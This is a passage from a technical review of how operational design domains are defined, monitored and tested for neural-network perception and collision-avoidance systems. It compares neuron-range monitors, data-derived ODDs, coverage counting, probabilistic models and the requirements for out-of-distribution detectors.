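The monitor can't detect mistakes by the characteriser. Like any trained network used as a precondition, the characteriser leaves out images that it fails to recognise, even if every neuron is within its range. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability of such an omission, and their guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. This weaker guarantee still requires the network to behave safely on all the training images that the characteriser misclassified.

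This boundary lies in activation space, the space of the network's internal values. It defines a set of images only indirectly, and checking whether an image belongs means running it through the network. Nobody can tell from the range −0.1 to 0.6 how much rain it allows. Retraining also changes what the neurons respond to, so engineers then have to record the ranges again and repeat the proof.

### A boundary around recorded conditions

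Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive an ODD from recorded attribute values. Each record xᵢ, called an anchor, contributes a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)).

The matrix Σᵢ sets the width of the bell in each dimension. The method combines all N bells into one score, the affinity:

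α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)).

A condition x belongs to the ODD if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ.

Suppose the Capri project had recorded rainfall on two occasions, at 2 and 3 mm/h, and each bell had a standard deviation of 1 mm/h. The affinity would be 0.99 at 2.5 mm/h and 0.14 at 5 mm/h. With a threshold of 0.5, the derived ODD would run from 0.75 to 4.25 mm/h. It would exclude dry weather, because none was recorded, and most of the range up to 10 mm/h that the written ODD permits.

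The method sets the widths automatically, giving wide bells to anchors with close neighbours and narrow ones to isolated anchors. To choose ζ, engineers set some records aside and decide what share of similar conditions the ODD may wrongly exclude, for instance 10%. If they also supply forbidden conditions, the method narrows the bells that contribute most to the affinity at each forbidden point until that affinity is low enough.

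Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two aircraft collision avoidance systems, one vertical and one horizontal, whose ODDs were already known. They used 622,110 anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the test points the method accepted were inside the known ODD. With the 10% setting, however, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical system's ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either ODD.

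They also compared the method with a convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the data. They withheld all records from one region of the vertical system's data and checked how much of that region each method would wrongly include. The convex hull accepted 55% of the test points there, and the kernel method accepted 4%. Marking records from the region as forbidden reduced the kernel method's share to about 0.6%.

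More attributes make the derived region less stable. In an artificial test with five dimensions and sparse data, its overlap with the true region (shared volume divided by combined volume) was at most 3% at a threshold of 0.5 with the standard bell width, and up to 59% with a narrower one. Choosing ζ from held-out records kept the rate of wrong exclusions at its target in this test, but it doesn't control how much of the space outside the true region is wrongly included.

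The boundary lies in attribute space, so it still doesn't constrain any pixels. It also requires numerical attributes, so it's unclear how to include one like "vegetation". Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If the Capri shuttle had often driven over ice without an accident, the derived ODD would include ice.

### Counting tested combinations

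*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the written ODD and uses data to identify which parts of it engineers have tested. EASA expects test data to cover the whole ODD but doesn't specify how a developer should demonstrate this.

The method first merges related attributes, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, where possible. It then identifies dependencies between attributes and removes combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety. Finally, it divides each attribute into bins and counts the combinations of bins that contain at least one test.

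They applied it to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the intruder.

| Variable | Range | Initial bins | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | ±1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 values | 9 | 1 |

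The initial bins give 55,296,000 combinations. Reducing two variables to a single bin each leaves 192,000. Stefani and colleagues justify the reduction by noting that the intruder flies level in all their scenarios and that the previous advisory doesn't describe the geometry of the encounter.

Two filters then reduce the number to 76,416. The first removes altitude differences too large to close in the time left. With 6 seconds left, an aircraft that climbs or descends at 3,200 ft/min can cover 320 ft. Adding the 100 ft separation that counts as a near collision gives a limit of 420 ft. With more than about 26 seconds left, the limit exceeds 1,500 ft and the filter removes nothing. The second filter removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically.

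The data consisted of 1.97 million records from earlier experiments that were not designed for coverage. The records covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.4%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 that remained after filtering (2.6%). The method also lists the missing combinations, so engineers can turn them into new tests.

Stefani and colleagues say that the filters discard no combination relevant to safety. The first filter is consistent with this claim when the intruder is flying level, because it allows for the aircraft's maximum vertical rate. The second is harder to justify because it assumes that the aircraft will keep moving in its current direction. For example, an aircraft that is descending 200 ft below an intruder, 40 seconds before their closest approach, is safe unless the network tells the pilot to climb, and testing should check for that mistake. Reducing the previous advisory to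 one bin can also leave relevant cases untested, because a combination counts as covered after a test with only one of the nine advisories, even though the system's next advice can depend on which one it was.

The written ODD and the laws of motion determine the boundary, which again lies in attribute space. A single test in a bin shows only that someone tried those conditions, and Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. Yang and Rinard's tiles resemble these bins, but their method bounds the network's error for every image a tile can produce. The coverage method also leaves out unordered categories, such as the Capri agent types.

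### Adding probabilities to the ODD

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that covering all combinations is not enough, because a test result also depends on how often each one appears. His example classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set with nine cats for every dog and 86% when the proportions are reversed. With four cats for every three dogs, roughly the ratio in Germany, it scores 90.7%.

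Wiesbrock's solution is a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), which divides the ODD into classes of situations and assigns each class a probability. Ten attributes with five values each would produce almost 10 million classes, too many for engineers to enter the probabilities by hand. They therefore specify how often each value occurs overall and describe dependencies as functions, and an algorithm calculates the joint probabilities. He demonstrates the modelling for automatic trains, using attributes such as track curvature, signals and weather.

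Engineers should keep splitting classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any sample from the same class. Wiesbrock concedes that they can hardly do this systematically. For pedestrian detection, they would have to split by clothing and every other unlisted variable that affects the failure rate.

The model also yields a number of tests. If p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the expected rate, the number n must satisfy

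n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²,

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of wrongly failing a good system and wrongly passing a bad one. Suppose both risks are 5% and the true failure rate is half the limit. A limit of one failure in 1,000 then requires about 31,500 tests, and a limit of one in a million requires about 31.5 million.

An average error rate over the ODD can hide a class with a dangerously high rate. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector misses people with light skin at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and people with dark skin at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets a limit of 10⁻⁸, even though the second rate is twice that limit. Wiesbrock would apply the limit to each group separately. A formal proof avoids the problem because it covers every input in the set, however rare.

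This approach also differs from the coverage method in how it treats rare conditions. For example, the Capri ODD permits snow at night. Stefani and colleagues would require at least one test in those conditions, while a sample drawn from a PEON for London might not include any snowy nights.

| Method | What the data determine | Where the boundary lies |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Ranges of neuron values | Activation space |
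| Christensen and colleagues | The ODD itself | Attribute space |
| Stefani and colleagues | Which parts of the ODD have tests | Attribute space, taken from the written ODD |
| Wiesbrock | How often each class of situations occurs | Attribute space, drawn by experts |

None of the four approaches defines an explicit boundary in pixel space. Only the ranges of neuron values can serve directly as a precondition for a verifier, but these ranges no longer refer to attributes.

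### The argument against a human-centred domain

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that relying too heavily on a written domain gives false confidence. People describe the domain in terms of roads, weather and road users, but a network processes arrays of numbers, so the conditions in which it works may not match those categories. Fog may not be as difficult for a network as it is for people, and a network can fail where people see no difficulty. In one of their examples, a detector classified street art on a building as a bus.

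A more serious example is the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The automated driving system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and lost track of her path each time. A more detailed ODD would have helped little, because almost any description of a city street would include a person with a bicycle. Ryan and McDermid expect that adding edge cases and training data would close only some of these gaps, possibly at disproportionate cost.

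One proposal is to use the written domain to design the network and then probe the trained network to find its actual domain. Engineers would look for gaps between the two and judge how dangerous each one is. They would retrain the network only if a gap posed a severe risk and the rest of the system had no better way to deal with it.

The runway detection results support the diagnosis, since the detector failed on almost a fifth of the images its ODD monitor accepted. The remedy is less developed. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible it is, and they need a way to translate the network's internal model back into real-world terms. The neuron ranges from the A9 study have no such translation. Retraining can also change the actual domain, so engineers would have to repeat the interrogation after each update.

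### The case for a written domain

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that developers make safety claims relative to a defined ODD. It uses the example of a traffic sign detector for the European market to show how this helps to classify failures. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the network may not have learned the rare sign because the training data contain too few examples. The network may also miss a sign because of how its developers trained it.

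If the network's own domain replaced the written one, the rare European sign would count as outside the domain, like the Chinese one. But the European sign would still be on the road, and under the written ODD, missing it is a fault that someone has to correct.

Regulators and operators also need conditions they can check. A dispatcher can keep the shuttle in the depot when a gauge shows more than 10 mm/h of rain, but can't act on a neuron range before the vehicle sets off. Gaps in the data also carry over to any boundary learned from them, as with the missing dry day in the rainfall example.

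Ryan and McDermid still start from the written domain, so the disagreement is mainly about how far to rely on it. *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems* takes a middle position, and its method centers on bridging the gap between the two levels.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the ODD distribution from the sensor data distribution. The ODD distribution is semantic and describes how often different kinds of weather, roads and road users occur. The sensor data distribution describes the resulting pixels or LiDAR points. A camera and a LiDAR scanner on the same vehicle share an ODD distribution but have different sensor data distributions. An ageing camera changes only the sensor data distribution, while the arrival of electric scooters changes both.

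Abrecht and colleagues accept that an ODD can only be a coarse description, because specifying it down to the pixels is impossible. They use it to plan data collection and rely on recordings from varied real conditions to supply the unspecified details. On this view, a written domain is still worth having, but Ryan and McDermid are right that it describes the sensor data poorly, so checking attributes can't replace checking the images and the network.

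### Requirements for a detector that uses both domains

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that differ too much from the training data. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, argue that the usual performance scores for such detectors don't establish safety, and set two requirements on the inputs that a detector accepts:

- They must all lie inside the domain that people have specified.
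- They must all lie in the region where the network is certain of its predictions.

The first requirement preserves the written ODD, and the second accounts for the network's own limits, as Ryan and McDermid want. Engineers can check the two separately. They can test certainty without relying on the network's confidence score by adding small random changes to an input and seeing how the predictions change.

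Cheng and colleagues expect the evidence for both requirements to be statistical, since a formal proof of either would be difficult. They suggest collecting images from a fleet over a long period, such as a year, including images from outside the ODD. A manufacturer could do this by first selling the sensors as part of a driver assistance system, which owners would use in all kinds of conditions, and later adding automated driving with a restricted ODD.

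The first requirement can't be met with images alone when the ODD depends on something the camera can't see. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a system restricted to Munich. A standard detector is unlikely to distinguish a street there from one in another German city, so they recommend specifying the domain through semantic attributes such as weather and the features of pedestrians. The city limit would still need a position check, like any geofence.

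The two requirements only limit what the detector accepts, so a detector that rejects every image satisfies both. Developers must therefore also specify what share of images from inside the ODD it must accept. For the Capri shuttle, they would need a separate share for each of rain, snow and night, because a high average could come almost entirely from dry days.
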